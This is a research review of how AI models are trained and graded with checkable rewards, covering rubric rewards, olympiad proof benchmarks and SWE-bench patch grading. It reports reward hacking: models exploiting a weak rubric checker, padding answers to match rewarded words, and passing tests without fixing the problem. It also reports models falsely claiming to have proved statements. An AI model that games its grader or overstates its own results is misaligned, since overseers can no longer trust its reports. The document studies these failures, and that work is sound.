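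Rewarding facts directly can also work, within limits. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) rewarded correct answers to factual questions, and models then recalled more facts on questions held out of training. The method failed when a model almost never got the questions right at the start. Published gains in this area may be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated a method that rewards the accuracy of long answers, but with a smaller training budget. The share of accurate claims rose by 1.1 points in biographies and 2.8 points on another test, about a tenth of the published improvement, and the answers became less detailed.

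### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of things that a good response to a particular request should do. Rubrics let developers reward more of a skill than its final answer, while keeping some of the explicitness of a verifier. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. One version of their reward has a judge decide whether the response meets each criterion, and calculates

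reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, a response that meets all but the important one scores 2.2 ÷ 2.9, or 0.76. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the stored one, the reward is the same as in RLVR.

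Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9 per cent when the judge used in training simply rated each response from 1 to 10, 31.7 when the judge could see a reference answer, and 35.9 when the judge had a rubric based on that answer. About two-thirds of the 12-point improvement came with the reference answer alone. The judge with the rubric gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up fixed weights.

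HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it is a weak audit of rubric training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide a better one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, using either a weak or a strong language model to check answers against the rubric. A panel of three leading models then examined the criteria that the checker had newly marked as satisfied at each stage.

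With the weak checker, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of the new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. Typically, the checker had accepted a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, or had credited content that wasn't in the response. With the strong checker, the share that all three rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The better checker prevented most of this kind of score inflation.

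The model trained with the strong checker did not give better responses overall. When the panel of three judges used the rubrics, it preferred that model's responses on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

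This may be because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. That is a gain of about 13 points under the rubrics' weights, but only about 6 for a user who cares equally about both kinds of criteria. The rubric-based reward was meant to cover more of the construct, but it still underrepresents it because listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

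Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to judge the overall comparison and trained each version only once. The judges may have preferred the original model partly because they dislike long answers, though that probably doesn't explain the lower ratings for factual accuracy. A blind comparison by doctors would be more conclusive than another panel of models.

Programs can also grade some features of open-ended writing. Jiang and colleagues rewarded responses for using important words from reference answers in their original order, and also checked length and formatting automatically. When they rewarded the words in any order, the model padded its responses to include as many as possible, and it averaged 17.8 on the open-ended benchmarks, compared with 31.1 when the order counted.

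Extending the reward to open-ended requests need not make a model much worse at mathematics. Jiang and colleagues replaced half of their 10,000 mathematics problems with open-ended requests graded in this way. The model's average on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9 per cent, the same as with mathematics alone, and its open-ended average rose from 22.6 to 30.7. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study with a similar result, in which combining a verifier for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either reward alone.

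## Olympiad mathematics: from final answers to proofs

The AIME gives no marks for proofs, and a program can't grade a proof in ordinary language by comparing it with a stored answer. If training on final answers improves mathematical reasoning as a whole, models should also get better at proofs that earn them no reward. The best models did improve, going from failing almost every olympiad problem in spring 2025 to solving whole exams in summer 2026. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from training on final answers, because developers found ways to reward proofs directly over the same period.

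### The 2025 USAMO

The United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a six-problem exam taken over two days by students who qualify through the AIME and other contests. Each problem is worth seven points, and contestants must prove their claims. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to eleven reasoning models, some of them within hours of its release. Each model tried each problem four times.

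Four experienced olympiad mathematicians graded the solutions. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem and practised on three problems from the previous year. Two graders then marked each solution independently, giving partial credit and noting the first serious error.

Seven of the eleven models scored below 5 per cent. Out of 42 points, o3-mini averaged 0.9 and o1-pro 1.2. The four best were the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 (12.6), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0), and they earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Their scores are less certain than the others because the graders could tell that these solutions came from later models. Three of the four also came out after the problems were public, so they may have been trained on solutions.

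The most common error was faulty logic. Models also relied on unproved assumptions, and o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it trivial. Several models generalized a pattern from small cases without proving it. Mistakes in algebra and arithmetic were rare, except in the original DeepSeek-R1. Training on final answers would tend to produce this mix of errors, because a missing justification changes the answer less often than an arithmetic mistake does.

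The fifth problem shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. It asks for which positive integers k the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), C(n, 1), ..., C(n, n), divided by n + 1, is an integer for every positive integer n. With n = 2, the expression is

(1 + 2ᵏ + 1) ÷ 3

This is an integer exactly when k is even, so one line of arithmetic rules out every odd k and suggests the right answer, "all even k". Almost all the work is in proving that every even k succeeds for every n. A final-answer contest would give full marks for the guess, but no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

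One model, QwQ, worked out that even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a boxed answer, which they think leads models to look for one even when a problem doesn't need it. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare QwQ with a copy trained another way.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

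These results alone don't measure the gap between answers and proofs, because USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems. A model that scores 90 per cent on AIME and 5 per cent on USAMO might be bad at proofs, or it might be unable to solve hard problems of any kind. Distinguishing these explanations requires grading both answers and proofs on the same problems.

### Answers and proofs on the same problems

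Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, made this comparison. They recruited 13 judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 per cent of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability

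(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

which gives an error rate of about 5 per cent for each judge.

Part of the collection covers 112 final-answer problems from MathArena, which tests models on new competitions. The researchers gathered solutions with correct answers and had judges check the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on answers. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8 per cent, while o3's fell by almost 30 per cent. Only 59.5 per cent of o3's answers came with a correct proof. With 112 problems, the sampling error on such a figure is about 5 points, so neither chance nor the judges' mistakes can easily explain the difference between the models.

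So Gemini probably scored lower on USAMO than on AIME mostly because the problems were harder. But problems with a short answer may be easier to prove than the average olympiad problem, so the 8 per cent figure could understate Gemini's weakness at proofs.

Models with equal answer scores can differ this much because very different solutions can reach the same answer. On the fifth USAMO problem, for example, spotting the pattern leads to the right answer as reliably as proving it, so by Wen and colleagues' formula, rewarding the answer wouldn't favour the proof. Whether a model writes the proof then depends on other parts of its training, such as the worked solutions it imitated or a preference for short responses, and developers make different choices about these.

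A model may also have found a proof without writing it out in full. Reasoning models work privately before they respond, and one trained to be brief might leave out steps it had worked out. The judges marked only the written solution, so they couldn't tell whether a model had no proof or had explained one badly, though this makes little difference to a reader who needs to check the result.

One model can also be better than another at one kind of proof and worse at another kind, so a single contest isn't enough to determine which reasons better. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple logical language that a program can check line by line. They cite a reported score of 99.5 per cent for o4-mini on AIME 2025, but on one of their proof-writing tasks it scored 6 per cent, while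 o3 scored 22. In the Open Proof Corpus, however, o4-mini's correct answers came with valid proofs more often than o3's did.

### The 2026 olympiads

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental systems had achieved gold-medal scores on that year's IMO, but *MathArena* (2025) reports that the released models it tested scored below 40 per cent. Released models could solve problems of medium olympiad difficulty, but not reliably. According to Epoch AI's *Math Competitions*, the experimental systems solved all three IMO problems of that difficulty in their only attempt.

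The evidence from that summer was incomplete. *A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator* points out that no formal rules governed AI participation. The IMO publishes contestants' marks even when they score zero, but a company could withhold a poor result.

The results for the 2026 USAMO are easier to assess. They come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes MathArena's later work. The table compares each model's USAMO score with its average on final-answer contests, including AIME 2026 and a set of problems chosen because earlier models had failed them.

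| Model | Final answers (%) | USAMO 2026 proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 |

Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best model released before the previous year's contest scored just under 5 per cent on it. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 per cent, among the earlier models. Either way, the improvement is very large, and it came in writing proofs, which answer-based contests don't test. GPT-5.4's score is safer evidence than GPT-5.5's because GPT-5.5 came out after the 2026 problems were public.

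Some models still showed a gap between final answers and proofs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were four points apart on final answers but 48 points apart on proofs. Across the seven models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84, so answer scores still indicated roughly which models wrote good proofs, but they were a poor guide to any particular model's proof score. As the researchers say, six problems are too few to rank the models precisely, but a 48-point difference is hard to dismiss.

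Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, and the researchers rewrote much of it. Gemini then put every proof into a standard format so that style would not affect the marks. Three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked each proof out of seven. If their marks were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise, each model saw all three evaluations and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted.

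Finally, the researchers reviewed every solution themselves. For the two geometry problems, where some proofs included pages of algebra, they assumed that the three judges had together found all the errors, so they would have missed any mistake that all three judges overlooked.

Using the lowest of the judges' marks corrected for generous judges. With Gemini as the only judge, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 66.1 per cent instead of 47.0, and Gemini itself 85.7 instead of 74.4. GPT-5.4's marks for itself and these two models were within a point of the final scores. The reviewers had read the judges' explanations, which may have brought the reviewers' marks closer to the judges'. Even so, automatic grading had clearly improved since Petrov and colleagues' study, in which o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42 and human graders gave them 0.9.

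Four months later, Claude Opus 5 earned a perfect score of 42 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO without using tools, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The cutoff for a gold medal was 29. The contest took place in July and the model's knowledge cutoff was in May, so it can't have learned the solutions in training.

Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem, and three judge models accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Anthropic's own, and two of the three had graded too leniently on the USAMO. But human experts also marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance by Anthropic, and gave each full marks. The headline score therefore doesn't depend on the judge models, although the claim about the other 18 solutions does. If only 60 per cent of the model's solutions were sound, six chosen in advance would all pass about 5 per cent of the time, so the human check shows that most of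 the 24 were probably sound, but not that all of them were.

Like Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cline reported a perfect score on the 2026 IMO. Its *DeepSeek Wins IMO Gold on 12 Cents* gives that score to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only models graded the proofs, and they were not shown which system had written each one.

### Research problems

Olympiad problems have short solutions that rely on a fairly small set of methods. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on 77 problems that mathematicians wrote from their own research areas. Models could search the web and use mathematical software. The mathematician who wrote each problem graded the proofs from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had produced them, and a program checked the answers to follow-up questions.

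GPT-5.4 scored 75 per cent on the follow-up questions and solved an estimated 49 per cent of the main problems completely. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from 40 problems and the second from 62, and the researchers had human grades for only 39 of GPT-5.4's answers. They estimated the rest with a statistical model based on each problem's difficulty and each model's ability. A software error also cut short five of the 39 graded attempts. Without it, the share of complete solutions among the graded answers could have been up to 13 percentage points higher.

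Follow-up questions can also be easier than the problem itself. One problem asks for a closed formula for the number of certain graphs, for any genus g of at least 2, and the follow-ups ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. A model that finds a long sum instead of a closed formula can still calculate all three. One model submitted such a sum with a brief sketch of the argument and received 2 marks out of 3.

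Even so, scores on the final-answer and proof parts were only moderately correlated, at 0.51. In a separate test of the effect of tools, GPT-5.2 scored 73.5 per cent on the final-answer part, almost the same as GPT-5.4, but completely solved only an estimated 32 per cent of the main problems. Inconsistent grading partly explains why the correlation was not higher. When several mathematicians graded the same solution, they gave the same mark 56 per cent of the time and marks within one point of each other 90 per cent of the time.

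More recent models answer most research-level questions correctly and now differ mainly on other tasks. MathArena builds three benchmarks from new mathematics papers. In ArXivMath, the model gives a final answer. In BrokenArXiv, it is asked to try to prove a claim that a recent paper has shown to be false. It earns three points for saying that the claim is false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the claim, one for quietly changing it, and none for claiming to have proved it. In ArXivLean, the model writes a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The latest scores in *Beyond Benchmarks* are from September 2026 for ArXivLean and October for the other two.

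| Model | Final answers (%) | False claims (%) | Formal proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 80.2 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7 | 58.0 | 17.0 |

Gemini 4 Argon gave slightly more correct answers than Claude Opus 5.5 but did about half as well on false claims. A program that always replied "I can't prove this" would have scored 66.7 per cent on the false claims. So in autumn 2026, two models with similar answer scores could differ greatly in how much a mathematician should trust their proofs.

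The best models had also improved at admitting when they had no proof. The Open Proof Corpus contains more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Models admitted failure in only 114 of them, and o3 wrote 109 of those. GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in its 168 responses to the August 2026 version of BrokenArXiv. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said that it couldn't prove it in the other 91.

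Models have also solved previously unsolved problems. In December 2025, GPT-5 solved the first of the 23 open problems in *IMProofBench*. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism, described a later result as the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". The pace then increased sharply. djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the Mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The proof came with a version that Lean can check.

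An open problem has no published solution to memorise, and experts or a formal checker must verify its proof. These results therefore show that models trained with checkable rewards can do more than find short answers. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts.

The First Proof project avoids this by choosing its research problems in advance. For its second test, Scientific American reports, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, as journals do when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Even experts can't grade proofs at this level as mechanically as a program grades AIME answers, and some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

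### What closed the gap

One explanation is that training on final answers made models reason better, which eventually improved their proofs. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this, since a model trained only on final answers wrote sound working more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's small loss in the Open Proof Corpus also fits this explanation, although Google may have been rewarding proofs by then.

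Models with similar final-answer scores differ widely in their proof scores, which is the main evidence that transfer from finding answers to writing proofs is not the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, were 48 points apart on the USAMO. Something other than skill at finding answers must have differed, and an obvious candidate is how their developers rewarded written arguments.

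If a model writes its proof in the formal language Lean, a program can check the whole argument, so training can reward the proof itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three difficult competition problems in 2024, learned this way. But formal proofs are harder to write. In the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83 per cent of a set of undergraduate competition problems in ordinary language, while the best openly available formal system solved under 19 per cent of the benchmark those problems came from.

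The alternative is to train a model as a grader and use its marks as the reward. Dekoninck and colleagues did the first part, using GRPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters on the human verdicts in their corpus. These verdicts provided a checkable answer for judging a proof, though not for writing one, so the model could be rewarded when it agreed with the human judge. Its accuracy in judging new proofs rose from 70.7 to 83.8 per cent, close to that of much larger models.

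DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the complete method. The company trained a verifier on proofs that experts had marked, so that it could find the flaws in a proof and score it. A further check penalised the verifier for inventing flaws. DeepSeek then trained a second model to write proofs. Most of this model's reward came from the verifier's score, and a smaller part came from assessing its own proof honestly. As the proofs improved, the company used more computation to check them and retrained the verifier on the results. The final system reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO.

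A model trained against a grader may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as happened with the weak checker in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's proofs are sound, and the grader accepts 95 per cent of sound proofs and 10 per cent of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would accept about 48 sound ones and 95 faulty ones, so two-thirds of the rewards would go to faulty proofs. As with final answers, training would still favour sound proofs on average, but would also reinforce whatever got faulty ones accepted.

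Human marking is the natural check on automatically graded proofs. At the 2025 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, the official jury graded a later DeepSeek model that used DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure for checking and revising its proofs. It scored 86 per cent, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. The jury had no part in the model's training, so the score is good evidence that the proofs were sound, but it doesn't show how much was due to training and how much to the checking and revising procedure.

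Such procedures can raise a model's score substantially without improving its ability to write a proof. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini's success rate on difficult problems rose from 26 to 47 per cent when it wrote eight proofs and chose one by comparing them in pairs. Claude Opus 5, however, had no external procedure for revising or selecting its proofs at the IMO, so its score can't be explained that way.

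Automatic graders still miss things that experts see. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct USAMO solutions, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. Two experts gave the same mark out of seven 58 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. This result looks worse for automatic graders than the one from the Open Proof Corpus, where GPT-5 matched human accuracy. But graders of the corpus only had to judge whether a proof was correct, and the errors were ones that models had made naturally. Planted errors are a harder test, and perhaps a more relevant one for a grader whose marks a model is trained to maximise.

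Statements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that they went beyond final answers. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said that the company's system wrote proofs in ordinary language under contest conditions, without tools. OpenAI described the techniques as general-purpose, and Wei wrote that progress on long proofs meant going beyond rewards that are clear-cut and easy to verify. When Google DeepMind announced its own result in July 2025, it said that it had trained its system with new reinforcement learning methods on data that included theorem proving, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on IMO problems.

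Neither company has said what graded the proofs during training, how often the grader was wrong, or what share of the reward still came from final answers. Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude Opus 5 doesn't mention proofs. Scientific American notes that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a journal, and quotes the mathematician Jim Portegies, who blames commercial interest for the secrecy.

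On this evidence, rewards for whole proofs probably account for much of the improvement in proofs, at least for the systems whose developers have described them. Nobody outside the companies can say how much training on final answers contributed. An experiment could test this by training two copies of one model on the same problems, one with rewards for final answers and the other with rewards from a proof grader. Mathematicians would then mark the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. If the copies did equally well, transfer from answers to proofs would be enough to explain the improvement.

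### Solving problems and understanding them

Now that models can write proofs, some mathematicians have asked whether proofs are the right thing to measure. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao argued that the field needs to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). In September, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

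This argument concerns construct validity. When only people solved hard problems, the proxy worked well, because someone who proved a major theorem could normally explain the idea, teach it and apply it elsewhere. A system trained to produce proofs might not be able to do those other things. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, makes a similar point in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, where he describes the goal of mathematical research as human understanding. The companies are interested in general reasoning instead. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes their bet that automating proof is a key to it, and a theorem could be good evidence of such reasoning even if no mathematician learned anything from the proof.

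The best reply to the medallists is that a proof can do more than certify that a statement is true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which showed why the theorem holds, connected it to elliptic curves and modular forms, and introduced techniques that others could use. A proof written by a machine can do the same if people study it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. One of the mathematicians grading *IMProofBench* admitted learning a fairly fundamental solution from the models.

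The reply works for proofs that people can read and have time to read. Even correct proofs vary in readability from model to model. The graders of the 2026 USAMO found GPT-5.4's solutions clear and well organised, while some other models left out important details or buried them in long paragraphs. If models produce theorems faster than mathematicians can absorb them, the number of solved problems will rise faster than understanding. Counting solved problems can't show whether that is happening. Better evidence would be whether mathematicians start using ideas from these proofs in their own work.

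## Software repair: passing the tests and being merged

Programs are easier to grade than proofs because a computer can run them. AI developers grade programs this way in both training and benchmarks. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for training software agents as giving a reward of 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. SWE-bench Verified, the most cited benchmark for work on whole software projects, uses the same grading rule. Anything the tests don't check may therefore affect neither the training reward nor the benchmark score.

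### How the benchmark grades a patch

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from an "issue", usually a bug report, in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before a developer fixed the issue, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken things that already worked. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

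Passing the tests shows that the program behaves correctly in the cases tested, but not how the model achieved this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that a repair of the underlying cause and a workaround that hides the symptom can both pass.

The tasks also cover a small part of what software engineers do. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87 per cent of the tasks are bug fixes and that annotators thought an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten within an hour. Engineers also design systems, add features and work out what a vague request means. They have to write code that others can read, check and change.

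Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing contributions written by AI. The practitioners wanted a limited scope, reasons that made sense for the project, checks beyond the automated ones, a contributor who answers questions, and someone who takes responsibility for the code afterwards. The last two aren't properties of the code, so no test of the code could detect them.

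Open-source projects already judge most of this when they review patches. A contributor submits a patch as a "pull request", and a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, decides whether to merge it. Maintainers' decisions can therefore serve as a check on the test score.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of this kind. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

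The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. METR used this figure as a baseline, to allow for reviewers who were inconsistent or unusually strict:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate ÷ 0.68

For example, if maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50 per cent. The automated score needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

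On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of issues and that maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39 per cent of the models' test-passing patches, compared with 68 per cent of the human ones.

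The baseline comes from 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent. That would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42 and 62 per cent. Even with a baseline of 55 per cent, the average gap would be about 16 points.

METR also asked maintainers for their main reason for rejecting each patch, and the reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more accepted than 3.7, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas 3.7's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

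Some of these patches were rejected for problems that are hard to test for, such as wordy code or code that ignores the project's conventions. Others were rejected because they didn't work or broke something else. Better tests could have caught many of those failures, so the benchmark also misses some of the skill that can be tested automatically.

### A gap and a growing gap

The 24-point gap is evidence of construct underrepresentation. It would be evidence of narrowing through training only if it grew as models improved.

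METR's evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap grew in Sphinx and pytest but, if anything, shrank in scikit-learn.

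The gap can also grow in percentage points even if the patches that pass get no worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 58 per cent of passing patches, after adjustment, so that the gap is always 42 per cent of the automated score. In METR's sample, that score rose from about 32 per cent for the oldest model to about 66 per cent for the newest, so the gap would have grown from 13 to 28 points in some fifteen months. That is about 11 points a year, slightly more than METR observed. The benchmark would overstate the improvement in points, but a passing patch would be as likely to deserve merging as before. A fall in the share of passing patches that maintainers accept would be a better sign of narrowing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's better code quality suggests that this share is rising instead.

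The study compared finished models from two companies. It did not observe their training and includes no information on how their developers rewarded them. The models also differ in size, data and much else, so even a clear trend could have had another cause.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers revise their work after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the problems, such as ignoring a project's conventions. The reviews were somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and might have recognised some of the human patches. The models did have one advantage, because the maintainers excused missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

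### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

The automated score has errors of its own. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the problems.

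Many of the 138 tasks had tests with faults that Messick would call irrelevant difficulty. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. For example, one task describes a single issue in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests cover all three issues that the developer's original change fixed.

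METR seems to have found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found one worth merging for only one issue. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that the meaning of such rates depends on which patches are counted and the standard used to label them, and both differ here. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model found difficult, and counted those whose tests could reject a correct patch. METR counted cases in which the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge, so a faulty test did not count if the patch was wrong anyway.

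METR's standard was also higher. Maintainers accepted only about 39 per cent of the patches that passed the tests, so one acceptable patch among the failures might mean that two or three of them worked. The sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent. Both findings can therefore be right. Wrongful rejections were probably too rare to change METR's result much, but they matter more as models improve, because faulty tasks make up a growing share of the unsolved ones.

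The audit implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are faulty. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10 per cent, after finding 14 invalid tasks among 40 that the five leading systems had all failed. Epoch AI published their estimate, and its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination, as other researchers had in mathematics benchmarks. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. While solving a task from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't explicitly specify, and correctly stated that it was added in a later release. These examples show that some of the answers were in the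 models' training data, but not how much this raised their scores.

Later scores suggest that having seen the original fixes helped a good deal. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97 per cent by September 2026. That leaves 15 failures, so if the tasks hadn't changed, the system passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some may have been solvable with a lucky guess, but a model that has never seen the original fix is unlikely to guess very often a function name that the task doesn't mention.

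Contamination may also have affected METR's study. A model that remembers the original fix will write code that a maintainer has already accepted, which would raise its merge rate as well as its test score. The gap between passing the tests and being merged could therefore be larger on new issues.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and 731 of them are public. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the public tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Engineers reviewed them separately and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

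This time the faults included tests too lax to catch incomplete fixes, so SWE-bench Pro can credit unfinished work as well as reject finished work. Lax tests were the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. A model scoring 80.3 per cent fails only 144 tasks, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

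### Newer models and stricter reviews

The models in METR's study are now old, but *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark that applies maintainers' standards to newer ones. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, with a list of criteria for each. The grader runs tests and checks whether the patch stays within its proper scope and whether the model's own tests fail on the old code, as they should. A language model judges readability and design. A patch that misses any criterion designated a "blocker" scores zero.

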